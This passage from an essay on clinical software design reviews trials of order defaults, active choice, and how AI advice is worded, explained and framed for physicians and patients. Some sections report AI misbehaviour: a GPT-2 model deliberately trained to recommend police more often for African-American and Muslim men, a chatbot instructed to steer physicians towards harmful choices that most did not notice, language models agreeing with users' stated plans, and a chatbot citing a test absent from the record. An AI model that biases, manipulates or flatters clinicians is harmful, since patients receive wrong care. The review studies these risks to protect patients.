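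Small details of a menu can matter too. Grouse, Waung and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral "nudges" in the electronic health record to reduce waste and misuse*, describe three changes at the University of California, San Francisco:

- Physicians often ordered a scan of the abdomen when they wanted the abdomen and pelvis, probably because "CT abdomen" came first alphabetically. Adding a space before the slash in "CT abdomen/pelvis" moved that entry to the top. The share of correct orders rose from about 90% to 95%.
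- For the epilepsy drug phenytoin, the hospital put two blood tests on one form and ticked the cheaper, faster one, which is nearly always the right test. Its share rose from 92% to 100%.
- Patients who needed a sedative for a scan often received as many tablets as people who took the drug regularly, because the order form's default quantity was meant for regular users. The hospital added a separate order for two tablets. The share of sedative orders for two or fewer low-dose tablets rose only from 13% to 22%.

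The changes took three, six and 16 hours of staff time respectively, so a hospital can make many of them. But Grouse and colleagues compared orders before and after each change, and couldn't check what happened to patients. This makes the perfect score for phenytoin a little worrying. All 149 orders were for the usual test, and if any of those patients needed the other test, a mistake was counted as a success. In the sedative example, a bad default hurt some patients by leading to larger quantities, which no physician had deliberately chosen for a single scan.

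Results are less consistent for opioids. Three randomised trials covering 18,186 visits tested a default of ten tablets. Their combined results suggest that it reduced the share of patients who received large packs by 14 percentage points, but the plausible range extends from a 51-point reduction to a 23-point increase. In one trial, a lower default quantity increased overuse. A possible reason is that a default of ten can persuade a physician who would have prescribed 20 tablets to prescribe fewer, but can also persuade one who would have prescribed six to prescribe more.

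Wang and Groene's 2020 conclusion that defaults were consistently effective now looks too optimistic, at least for reducing unnecessary care. By January 2025, researchers had completed only six randomised trials of defaults for that purpose. The results were mixed and the evidence was mostly weak. Many of the earlier successes came from before-and-after studies. Altinger also objects that researchers usually count prescriptions or scans without checking whether each was right for the patient. She mentions a campaign that reduced opioid prescriptions while prescriptions rose for gabapentinoids, another group of pain drugs.

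### Defaults for patients an algorithm selects

Software can choose which patients get a default, even when the default itself is fixed. The largest trials of this approach concern palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of seriously ill people. Hospitals have too few palliative care specialists, so deciding which patients see one also means deciding how to divide the specialists' limited time.

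Courtright's team studied hospital patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. In the default phase of the trial, the software ordered a palliative care consultation unless the physician cancelled it. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar default for outpatients with advanced cancer. If the physician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment. Physicians who opted out were asked for a reason. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), oncologists who did not opt out automatically received text messages reminding them to talk with patients about their illness and priorities.

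| What happened by default | How the software selected patients | Change in care | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation for older inpatients (11 hospitals, 24,065 patients) | Fixed criteria: age and diagnosis | Consultations: 16.6% to 43.9% | No change in length of stay; similar death rates in hospital |
| Referral for cancer outpatients (15 clinics, 562 patients) | Points score based on a guideline | Completed visits: 8.3% to 43.9% | No change in quality of life or survival |
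| Reminder to oncologists (9 clinics, 20,506 patients) | Machine-learning model that predicted death within six months | Conversations at high-risk patients' visits: 3.4% to 13.5% | No change in hospital deaths; quality of life not measured |

Many buyers now want to know about software that uses a prediction to preselect one of several treatments, but none of these trials tested it. Only Manz and colleagues used a trained predictive model, and it selected patients for a conversation instead of choosing between treatments. The score in the second trial was a sum of points. The INSPIRE prompts for antibiotics come closer to a personalised therapy default, because they recommended a standard drug based on each patient's estimated risk.

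All three interventions clearly changed care. In both cancer trials, the intervention also reduced the use of cancer drugs in the last two weeks of life, from 16.1% to 6.5% of those who died in one trial and from 10.4% to 7.5% in the other. Such late treatment rarely helps, so this is probably good for patients, although the larger drop is based on 14 patients in one group and six in the other. There is no sign that patients lived longer, and they didn't report feeling better where researchers asked them.

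The consultations may still have helped. Only 78 patients in the trial by Parikh and colleagues answered a follow-up questionnaire after 24 weeks. In earlier trials where palliative care improved quality of life, patients had frequent visits soon after diagnosis, which a default referral doesn't guarantee. A hospital that wants a default to improve its patients' health has to check that the treatment it leads to works in the form they will get.

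The low opt-out rates could equally reflect acceptance or inertia. Physicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, which Courtright took as a sign that they found the orders acceptable, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*. The cancer trial offers a useful check because the nurse also asked the patients. Physicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients, and 99 of the remaining 265 patients didn't agree to a visit. Patients therefore turned down the proposal far more often than physicians did, and a default that went straight from the software to an appointment would have missed their objections.

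Defaults don't create more staff, either. The hospitals in Courtright's study didn't have to hire anyone, and perhaps for that reason, only about half of the patients got a consultation even with the default. If there aren't enough specialists for all the orders, the decision about whom they see first moves from the physician who places the order to the person who schedules the appointments. In the cancer clinics, the nurse used the algorithm's score to decide how urgent each visit was.

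Flagging patients seems to achieve less than default orders. In three Australian hospitals, researchers notified clinicians about 4,268 older patients at risk of treatment that wouldn't benefit them, but set no default action. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* reports no reduction in admissions to intensive care. An American trial, *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (2025), prompted intensive care clinicians to consider a patient's prognosis and offer treatment focused on comfort. Hospital stays didn't become significantly shorter, but the prompt about comfort-focused treatment raised discharges to hospice from 7.3% to 10.9%, according to CAPC, an American palliative care organisation. The patients and goals differed too much for a direct comparison with the default orders, but a flag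 plausibly achieves less because the clinician has to do all the work that follows.

### Active choice and required reasons

"Active choice" often means answering yes or no to a single proposal. At one Pennsylvania practice, the software prompted physicians to accept or cancel an order for a colonoscopy or mammogram when a patient was due for one. Wang and Groene report that orders for each test rose by about 12 percentage points compared with nearby practices. A similar prompt raised orders for flu vaccination by 6.6 points. These were not randomised trials, and an order for a colonoscopy doesn't mean the patient had one.

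A randomised trial on statin prescribing was less encouraging. Primary care physicians received an emailed list of eligible patients and had to choose whether to prescribe a statin for each one. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care, which could be due to chance. When the email also showed physicians how they compared with colleagues, the increase was 5.8 points and statistically significant. The two increases are too close together to establish that the comparison with colleagues made the difference. The list also arrived outside the consultation, when the physician couldn't talk to the patient.

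The yes-or-no format favors one treatment by naming only that one. That is fine for flu vaccination. For the woman with diabetes, "Prescribe the tablet: accept or cancel?" would satisfy a rule against preselection but still leave out the injection. A fairer version would list both and require her physician to choose, but the trials of vaccines, screening and statins don't show how well that works. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) goes further by having software at six Pennsylvania hospitals ask clinicians either to provide palliative care themselves or to call in a specialist.

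Software can also leave the options unchanged and prompt the physician for a reason. In the antibiotic trial, a physician who prescribed antibiotics for a cold was asked to write a justification that colleagues could read in the patient's record. If the physician left the box empty, the record stated that no justification had been given. Persell and colleagues point out that this makes not prescribing the default, even though no option is preselected, because only prescribing calls for an explanation. Both this prompt and regular comparisons with colleagues significantly reduced antibiotic prescribing in the full trial.

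Requiring physicians to justify a choice can shift a lot of spending. Cancer physicians at Pennsylvania could choose between zoledronate, at $215 a year, and denosumab, at $26,000. When the department's leaders endorsed the cheaper drug and gave physicians feedback, the probability of prescribing it rose by 26% relative to usual care. When physicians also had to justify denosumab to the pharmacy, the increase was 44.9%. Harrison and Patel present this as a success, which it is if the drugs are equally good for the patient. For a patient who would do better on the expensive drug, the extra paperwork is a form of rationing that she won't see.

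### Whether defaults narrow or widen differences between patients

The trial by Parikh and colleagues offers some hope that defaults can make care more equal. Under usual care, 9.4% of non-Hispanic white patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 3.9% of all other patients. With the default, the rates were 41.3% and 53.0%, so the gap reversed. Manz and colleagues found something similar for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Conversations took place at 0.9% of their visits before the reminders and 5.2% afterwards, while the rate for all patients rose from 1.3% to 4.4%.

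A default could plausibly have this effect because a referral no longer depends on the physician thinking of it. If physicians think of referral less often for some patients, those patients gain most when the software makes referral the default for everyone. The gap between cancer types also narrowed. Under usual care, 5.5% of patients with lung cancer had a palliative care visit, compared with 17.2% of those with digestive cancers. With the default, about 45% of each group had one.

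The evidence on race and income is weak, though. The difference between racial groups could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the non-white group included patients with no recorded ethnicity. The Medicaid result is statistically significant, but it was the only significant one among comparisons by age, race, sex, insurance and clinic type, and making that many comparisons makes a false positive more likely.

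Both trials also gave patients something extra by default. A default that withholds care may have the opposite effect, as in the invented case of the quiet patients who didn't ask for the costly therapy. An algorithm can only help patients whose data it has. Parikh and colleagues excluded people with no earlier data in the electronic record, so their trial provides no information about newcomers like the 200 in the invented diabetes practices.

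### When to use a default and when to require a choice

A default is defensible when one option suits nearly everyone who will get it, and physicians can be relied on to notice some of the exceptions. How many exceptions are too many depends on how well active choice would work instead. Let u be the share of patients for whom the default is wrong, and s the share of those cases in which the physician notices and changes it. If nobody changes a correct default, the share of patients who end up with the wrong treatment is u(1 − s). Under active choice, physicians make some mistakes too, in a share e of all cases. The default produces fewer errors when

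u(1 − s) < e.

As an invented example, suppose physicians correct half of the wrong defaults (s = 0.5) and choose wrongly 5% of the time when nothing is preselected (e = 0.05). A default then leads to fewer wrong choices than active choice if it is wrong for fewer than 10% of patients. Defaulting to generic drugs is wrong far less often than that. If 40% of patients like the woman with diabetes would be better off with the injection, preselecting the tablet leaves 20% of them with the wrong drug, four times as many as active choice would. At 15 seconds per decision, active choice for 1,000 such patients takes physicians a little over four hours.

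The formula weights all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. An unnecessary phone call from a nurse is a nuisance, whereas a month's supply of sedatives can injure someone. The more serious or permanent the harm, the fewer exceptions a hospital should tolerate before it gives up the default. It should be especially strict with defaults that withhold costly care, because patients can decline a referral they don't want but can't object to missing the injection if they never hear of it.

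Active choice is better when the right answer depends on what the patient wants, when experts disagree, or when the record lacks the information needed to recognise exceptions. For the woman with diabetes, the software should show the tablet and the injection with neither ticked and require her physician to pick one, preferably after asking her. If the hospital wants to limit the injection because of its price, it should state the limit as a rule instead of preselecting the tablet.

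Defaults fail when physicians accept them out of habit. If physicians rarely change a default, it may be excellent, or they may have stopped reading it. To find out, someone has to look at cases where the default was clearly wrong and count how often physicians corrected it. The default also has to be reviewed again whenever the evidence, the price or the patient population changes, because physicians who have stopped reading it won't notice that it is out of date.

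Active choice fails when people click through it. A physician who faces 30 forced choices in a morning will soon pick whatever gets him to the next screen. Since each extra prompt makes him less attentive to the others, a hospital should save forced choices for decisions that differ between patients, and suppress them when the record already rules an option out. It can also direct the prompt to someone other than the physician. After the first flu vaccine prompts, Pennsylvania moved the question to the medical assistants who checked patients in. They asked the patient and prepared the order for the physician to review, and vaccinations rose by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 when physicians had to answer the prompt themselves.

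## Wording the proposal for physicians

Even if the software lists the tablet and the injection with neither ticked, somebody has to write the accompanying text. For the invented woman with diabetes, it could be a command, such as "Add the tablet", or a finding, such as "Blood sugar still above target after six months on metformin". Either can appear before or after her physician decides, with or without an explanation, and can sound more or less certain. In most experiments on these choices, researchers plant mistakes in the advice and see how many physicians follow them. A hospital also needs to know how much good advice its physicians would ignore under the same wording.

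### Command or finding

The founding experiment on this choice, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, choosing the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

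One group of participants decided without software. The others got advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and 2,000 short example sentences were enough to train it to do this. The unbiased version did not treat these men differently. Some participants got the advice as a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others got it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

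The table shows odds ratios for the clinicians. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means the odds of calling the police were one and a half times as high.

| Advice | African-American compared with white men | Muslim men compared with no religion mentioned | Software suggested police compared with medical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased command | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
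| Biased command | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no significant bias without software or with biased flags, but with biased commands they called the police significantly more often for African-American and Muslim men. Non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical training did not appear to protect against the biased commands.

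The last column gives the strongest evidence that wording has an effect. Clinicians followed the biased model's commands but ignored its flags, and the gap between 2.82 and 0.87 is far too large to be chance. The evidence on race is weaker because the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be chance.

The two versions also differed in more than wording. When the model favoured medical help, the command version explicitly recommended it, while the flag version displayed nothing. Commands therefore steered clinicians towards either choice, while flags steered them towards only one, which may explain part of the gap.

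Choosing between the police and an ambulance also differs from choosing a therapy. The instructions linked violence with calling the police, so a clinician who believed the flag knew whom to call. A finding of high blood sugar leaves several treatments open, and a physician might act on it even less consistently.

### Findings with and without a recommendation

A later experiment casts doubt on whether findings alone are enough. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma providers, nearly all of them physicians, to work through 12 simulated cases of injured children under time pressure. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed neurosurgery. For some cases, they had no support. For others, a display collected the child's data and marked abnormal values. For the rest, the same display ended with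 a risk estimate and a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

With information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without support. Information alone brought no significant gain (odds ratio 1.26). The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either, so these results do not show that the recommendation made the difference.

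Some of the apparent benefit of the recommendation is also probably due to chance. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, after most participants had settled on an answer. Of the final answers chosen before then, 64% were correct in the cases with a recommendation and 55% in the cases with information only, although the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64% is somewhat inflated because it leaves out early mistakes that participants later corrected, but there were only 16 such corrections, too few to explain the whole gap.

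Eighteen participants took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them. One surgeon objected that many of these decisions "are based on values and not data". Fewer participants had concerns about the information display, which participants regarded as fairly objective. But a summary can mislead through what it emphasises or leaves out, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it should also show which information is missing. In the invented diabetes practices, "no heart disease on record" could mislead the physician of a new patient whose record starts in March, while "no records before March" would prompt the physician to ask her about heart disease.

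### How far physicians follow wrong advice

Researchers worried about wrong treatment advice before chatbots became common. Adam and colleagues cite Jacobs's 2021 study of antidepressant selection as evidence that inaccurate recommendations can significantly worsen clinicians' treatment decisions. Physicians in such studies see each case once and never learn how the patient fared, so they lack the experience that might correct their trust in bad software.

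*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this hope in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing.

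| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled hardly sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The label was a finding that described the patient without recommending anything, but it still shifted treatment by 33 to 42 percentage points. The hotline clinicians could compare a flag with a full description of the call, whereas these physicians had only the label and their own results. Descriptive wording probably protects physicians only if they have other information to compare it with.

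In the first experiment, the label also led to outcomes that seemed to confirm it. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them got the drug. A physician who looked only at recoveries would think the software was right. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare treated patients across the two groups. A hospital that monitors outcomes can be misled in the same way if its software withholds a useful therapy from a group of patients who then do worse.

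Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the classification may have been sensible, because nobody could know anything else about an invented disease. This is reasonable for the first experiment, where a typical physician treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. With so few patients, the recovery rates can differ by more than 20 percentage points by chance, so the physician's own results couldn't rule out that the classification was right. The physicians' judgments in the second experiment are harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and could see that they recovered about as often as the treated ones, yet physicians on average rated the drug as moderately effective or better.

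Physicians who agree with a software mistake might have made it without the software, because some cases mislead people and software alike. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that sees no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that when the software displayed a wrong diagnosis, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations. When the software kept its wrong diagnosis hidden, physicians still made the same mistake in 40.4% of consultations. The difference could be due to chance.

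Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers. Those who could consult a chatbot with planted errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*). The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot (NEJM Clinician, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*), so the effect on those who read the errors was presumably larger.

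Labelling advice as AI-generated doesn't seem to make physicians more cautious either. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. They rated an AI's consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought the advice came from. A hospital should still disclose that a proposal comes from software, but it shouldn't expect the disclosure to make physicians check the proposal more carefully.

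Chatbots raise a further difficulty because they write new text for every physician, so a committee can't approve their wording in advance as it can for an alert. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) describes an experiment in which 225 physicians discussed simulated cases with a chatbot. In some cases, researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them towards harmful choices. Physicians rarely made such choices with the normal version, but they did so in about half of the targeted decisions with the steering version. Most of the physicians who made harmful choices noticed nothing unusual, and experience gave no clear protection. The experiment measured deliberate manipulation, so it doesn't show how often ordinary products mislead physicians.

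### Before or after the physician's own judgement

Software can show its advice at once or wait until physicians have entered a provisional decision. Waiting prevents them from starting with the software's answer in mind, but people who have already committed to a decision tend to accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies with this result and add that users find such systems less useful.

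In the study, committing to an answer before seeing the recommendation protected nearly all the correct answers but also preserved most of the mistakes. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, participants switched to the right answer in only 15 of 66 decisions. When a wrong recommendation followed a right answer, they switched to the wrong one in two of 31.

Physicians sometimes change their minds when software disagrees with them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before they saw the software's answer. When the software disagreed, they accepted its diagnosis in 79.2% of cases. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. However, this software was usually right, and an image has a correct diagnosis that someone can confirm. Physicians may reasonably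 defer less often when choosing between two defensible drugs.

In the closest thing to a bedside test, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians set doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, saw an AI's suggested doses, and could then revise their own. They also had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

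The physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of the trials. They stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions, or 92% counting those for which they called a senior colleague. This is reassuring, but the unsafe suggestions were sudden overdoses or underdoses that most specialists would recognise. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe suggestions. Their initial doses had varied widely even when they had identical information, so some of these refusals may reflect ordinary disagreement.

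A hospital can also have the software respond only after a physician places an order that looks doubtful, as the INSPIRE antibiotic prompts did. Physicians then don't have to enter a provisional answer for the software. In an emergency, however, advice that arrives after the order may come too late, because the team has already started to act.

Physicians who consult a chatbot should write down their own view but leave it out of the question. Language models tend to agree with opinions users state, so an answer that confirms a physician's stated plan may do little more than repeat it.

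### With or without an explanation

Explanations often fail to help physicians recognise bad advice. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Jabbour in which 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing some clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

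One reason may be that physicians don't consult explanations when they most need them. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of the intensive care physicians. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the dose was unsafe, but they didn't look at the explanation more often. They also didn't go back to the patient's chart significantly more often to work out what was wrong.

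An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. In one case from Qazi's trial, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable cause of muscle weakness. The chatbot suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the physicians' case file. A physician who checked the file could have caught the error, but one in a hurry might assume that the chatbot had access to more of the record.

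According to Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations reduced excessive reliance on software in some studies and increased it in others, and they can raise clinicians' confidence even when the clinicians think the explanation is poor. Explanations may help more when the decision is hard or the stakes are high, because reading them is then worth the effort.

The kind of explanation probably matters too. Many systems list the data that weighed most heavily, such as "age 58, HbA1c 8.4%, weight 92 kg". This sounds scientific but gives the physician nothing to object to. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the proposal: "The software would propose the injection if the record contained heart disease." The physician can check that with one question. It also shows the rule for who gets the costly drug, which the list of data does not show. No experiment described here compared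 these two explanations for a therapy proposal, so a hospital should test the counterfactual version before relying on it.

### How certain the proposal sounds

A command sounds equally certain whether the software's confidence in a treatment is high or barely above its confidence in the alternative. Physicians need to know the difference, because they make most of their mistakes in close cases. In the trauma experiment, the odds of a correct decision were almost six times as high when the risk estimate was clear as when it was borderline. In a follow-up analysis of the borderline cases, a recommendation roughly doubled the odds of a correct decision compared with no support. Advice can therefore be most useful when the software's confidence is lowest, and hiding weak recommendations would lose that benefit.

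Software can also display its error rate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which 175 university students played clinicians and classified tissue samples with an AI's help. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third group got no figure. The study reports that a warning about errors reduces how much people adopt the AI's bias. Students with no medical knowledge may need such a warning more than physicians do, but it takes up only one line on the screen.

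That line should refer to patients like the one being treated. An overall accuracy of 90% is little help in treating a patient with kidney disease if the software has never been tested on such patients. Vinas and colleagues did not tell their physicians whether anyone had validated the classification, and they suspect the physicians assumed someone had. They think a label such as "experimental" would have made physicians pay more attention to the patients' actual recoveries.

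Words for probability need particular care because they can hide a price. The invented €5,000 therapy is worth its side effects above a 9.1% chance of response, and worth its cost to the payer above 27.3%. For a patient with a 20% chance, the software might display "response unlikely". This is true, and it is a finding rather than a command, but her physician will probably conclude that the therapy isn't medically worthwhile. An honest text would read: "Chance of response 20%. Expected benefit exceeds expected harm. The payer's limit is 27.3% because of cost." The physician would then know that the limit is a rationing rule, and could tell the patient about it or appeal.

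### From test cases to the clinic

Nearly all these experiments used written or simulated cases, called vignettes. Vignettes isolate the effect of wording well because every participant gets the same patient, and they put no one at risk. They are much less reliable for estimating how often physicians follow bad advice in practice, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

Physicians may follow bad advice more readily in an experiment than at work. In an experiment, they can't examine the patient, ask her a question or wait a day, and a mistake has no consequences for them. In the study with the invented disease, they also couldn't draw on their own knowledge. In a clinic, the patient can object, and a nurse or pharmacist may notice a strange dose. But colleagues can also make things worse. In the sepsis simulation, two junior physicians had decided to stop an unsafe suggestion, but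 they let it go ahead after the nurse argued with them.

On the other hand, participants in a study are probably more alert than a physician at the end of a shift. They also have good reason to be suspicious, because researchers often make the software wrong in a quarter to half of cases. An hour-long vignette can't reproduce the weeks of good experience that physicians have with a product that is wrong once in 50 cases. By the time it makes its first serious mistake, they may have stopped checking.

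Experiments also ensure that participants see the text, whereas most clinicians in the Australian back-pain trial didn't remember an alert. Even a well-worded finding has no effect on clinicians who close the window without reading it, and a flag may be easier to ignore than a command.

Legal responsibility is another difference between hospital practice and an anonymous online study. Several trauma physicians feared that overriding a recommendation could count against them in court or cause distrust in the team. If the hospital stores every recommendation in the record, a proposal worded as a command may therefore influence physicians more in a hospital than in such a study.

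### Protection and lost benefit

A hospital shouldn't weaken all its proposals to guard against the bad ones, because good advice is useful. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that, in a randomised trial, physicians with access to a chatbot performed better on several patient care tasks than colleagues without it. Those with access also spent more time on the cases, which may account for some of the improvement.

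The hotline experiment allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose clinicians call the police in 30% of cases when the software doesn't suggest it (an invented figure). With the odds ratios in the table, suggestions from the unbiased model would raise this to 54% if worded as commands and 40% if worded as flags. With the biased model, the figures would be 55% and 27%. If one treats the unbiased model's suggestions as good advice and the biased model's as bad, flags would lead to 14 fewer right decisions than commands for every 100 good suggestions, and 28 fewer wrong decisions for every 100 bad ones.

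Flags are then better than commands only if more than one suggestion in three is bad, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If a wrong decision does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold falls to one in five. Few hospitals would knowingly use software that bad, which favors commands. But the calculation is crude, since some of the biased model's suggestions were surely reasonable. The figure for good advice is also uncertain, because the difference between 2.74 and 1.57 could be due to chance. If flags weaken good advice less than it appears, they are the better choice at a much lower error rate.

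The average error rate can also mislead. Software may be wrong for 5% of all patients but for 40% of those with incomplete records. Commands would then work better for most patients but worse for this group, which is already underserved. A hospital that knows where its software is weak can have it recommend a treatment where tests have shown it to be reliable, and otherwise show only the finding with a note about the missing data.

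The wording should also depend on the type of decision. If a patient's kidney function is now too poor for metformin, the software should display "Stop metformin" and the laboratory result, because a physician could lose time on a vague flag or miss it. A command to choose the tablet or the injection would present a judgement about money and weight loss as if it were medical knowledge. The software should instead report that the woman's blood sugar is above target, list what each drug would do for her and what it costs, and leave the recommendation to her physician.

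## Presenting the proposal to the patient

The woman with diabetes will probably never see the screen that lists the tablet and the injection. Her physician reads the options in the order and wording shown there, then selects and rewords them for her. Gillman, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments*, describe both steps in cancer care. They argue that oncologists tend to stay with the treatment they regard as standard, and that patients are much more likely to choose whatever their physician presents as the default.

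An invented example shows how the two steps combine. Suppose physicians suggest the tablet to 50 of 100 such patients and the injection to the other 50, and always mention the alternative. If 80% of patients accept the suggestion and 20% ask for the other drug, 50 end up with each. The hospital then preselects the tablet, and physicians suggest it to 70 patients. If patients respond as before, 62 get the tablet, so their choices undo part of the shift. But physicians may repeat the software's wording to patients. If that wording favours the tablet, acceptance might rise to 90% for the tablet and fall to 70% for the injection, and 72 patients would get the tablet.

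The physician's wording seems to matter in real consultations too. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* (Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Fridman and colleagues of conversations in which physicians proposed surgery, radiation or active surveillance (regular check-ups instead of immediate treatment) to cancer patients. Words about surviving or dying of cancer seemed to influence what the patients chose. However, physicians may have talked more about death with patients whose cancer was more dangerous, and the danger itself would also affect the choice.

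### Survival or mortality

An experiment can rule that out by giving everyone the same disease. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer* gives these figures for a classroom version of the problem:

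| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, none dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Some participants read about the probability of living and others about the probability of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to those who read about living. *Puzzle*, a short retelling on a statistics website, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read about survival and 50% when they read about mortality. It doesn't name the study and calls the participants surgeons, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The effect probably occurs because the difference between ten deaths and none seems larger than the difference between 90 survivors and 100.

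Participants also chose surgery more often when they knew which treatment was which, and when they read life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to certain dates. Life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show how many patients die soon after the operation. A designer who displays only life expectancy can therefore steer the choice even with neutral wording.

Later studies mostly point in the same direction, but many are weak. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research on cancer treatment and rated the 1982 experiment as low quality. It gave the same rating to a 1989 study in which a toxic but more effective treatment became less appealing when the text mentioned only deaths, and to a 2011 study in which wording mattered for people who relied on the figures they had read instead of their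 own experience. A better-rated 2018 study found that more people chose amputation over saving a limb when the text compared the saved limb with a healthy one instead of with an amputation. But those two comparisons give different information, so the study didn't test wording alone.

Some experiments find no effect. In *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 students read positively or negatively worded summaries of medical evidence, and their willingness to use the treatments hardly differed. But they judged each treatment by itself, whereas the lung cancer problem requires people to weigh an early risk against a later benefit. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports moderate to strong evidence from the wider literature that positive or negative wording changes how people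 perceive a probability and what they do or intend to do.

Wording may influence the advice people give more than the choices they make for themselves. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave 404 first-year medical students in China a similar cancer problem. Half chose for themselves and half advised a patient, on a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery).

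| Wording | Choosing for oneself | Advising a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 2.64 | 3.41 |
| Both | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| Mortality only | 2.28 | 2.16 |

The wording shifted the students' advice by 1.25 points. It shifted their own choices by only 0.36 points, which could be chance. The paper contradicts itself about whether the difference between the two roles is significant, although the averages suggest that it is. The participants were also first-year students, not experienced physicians. If physicians react similarly, a balanced leaflet for patients won't remove the influence of wording, because a physician who has read one-sided text may already have settled on a recommendation. The physician's screen therefore needs balanced text as well.

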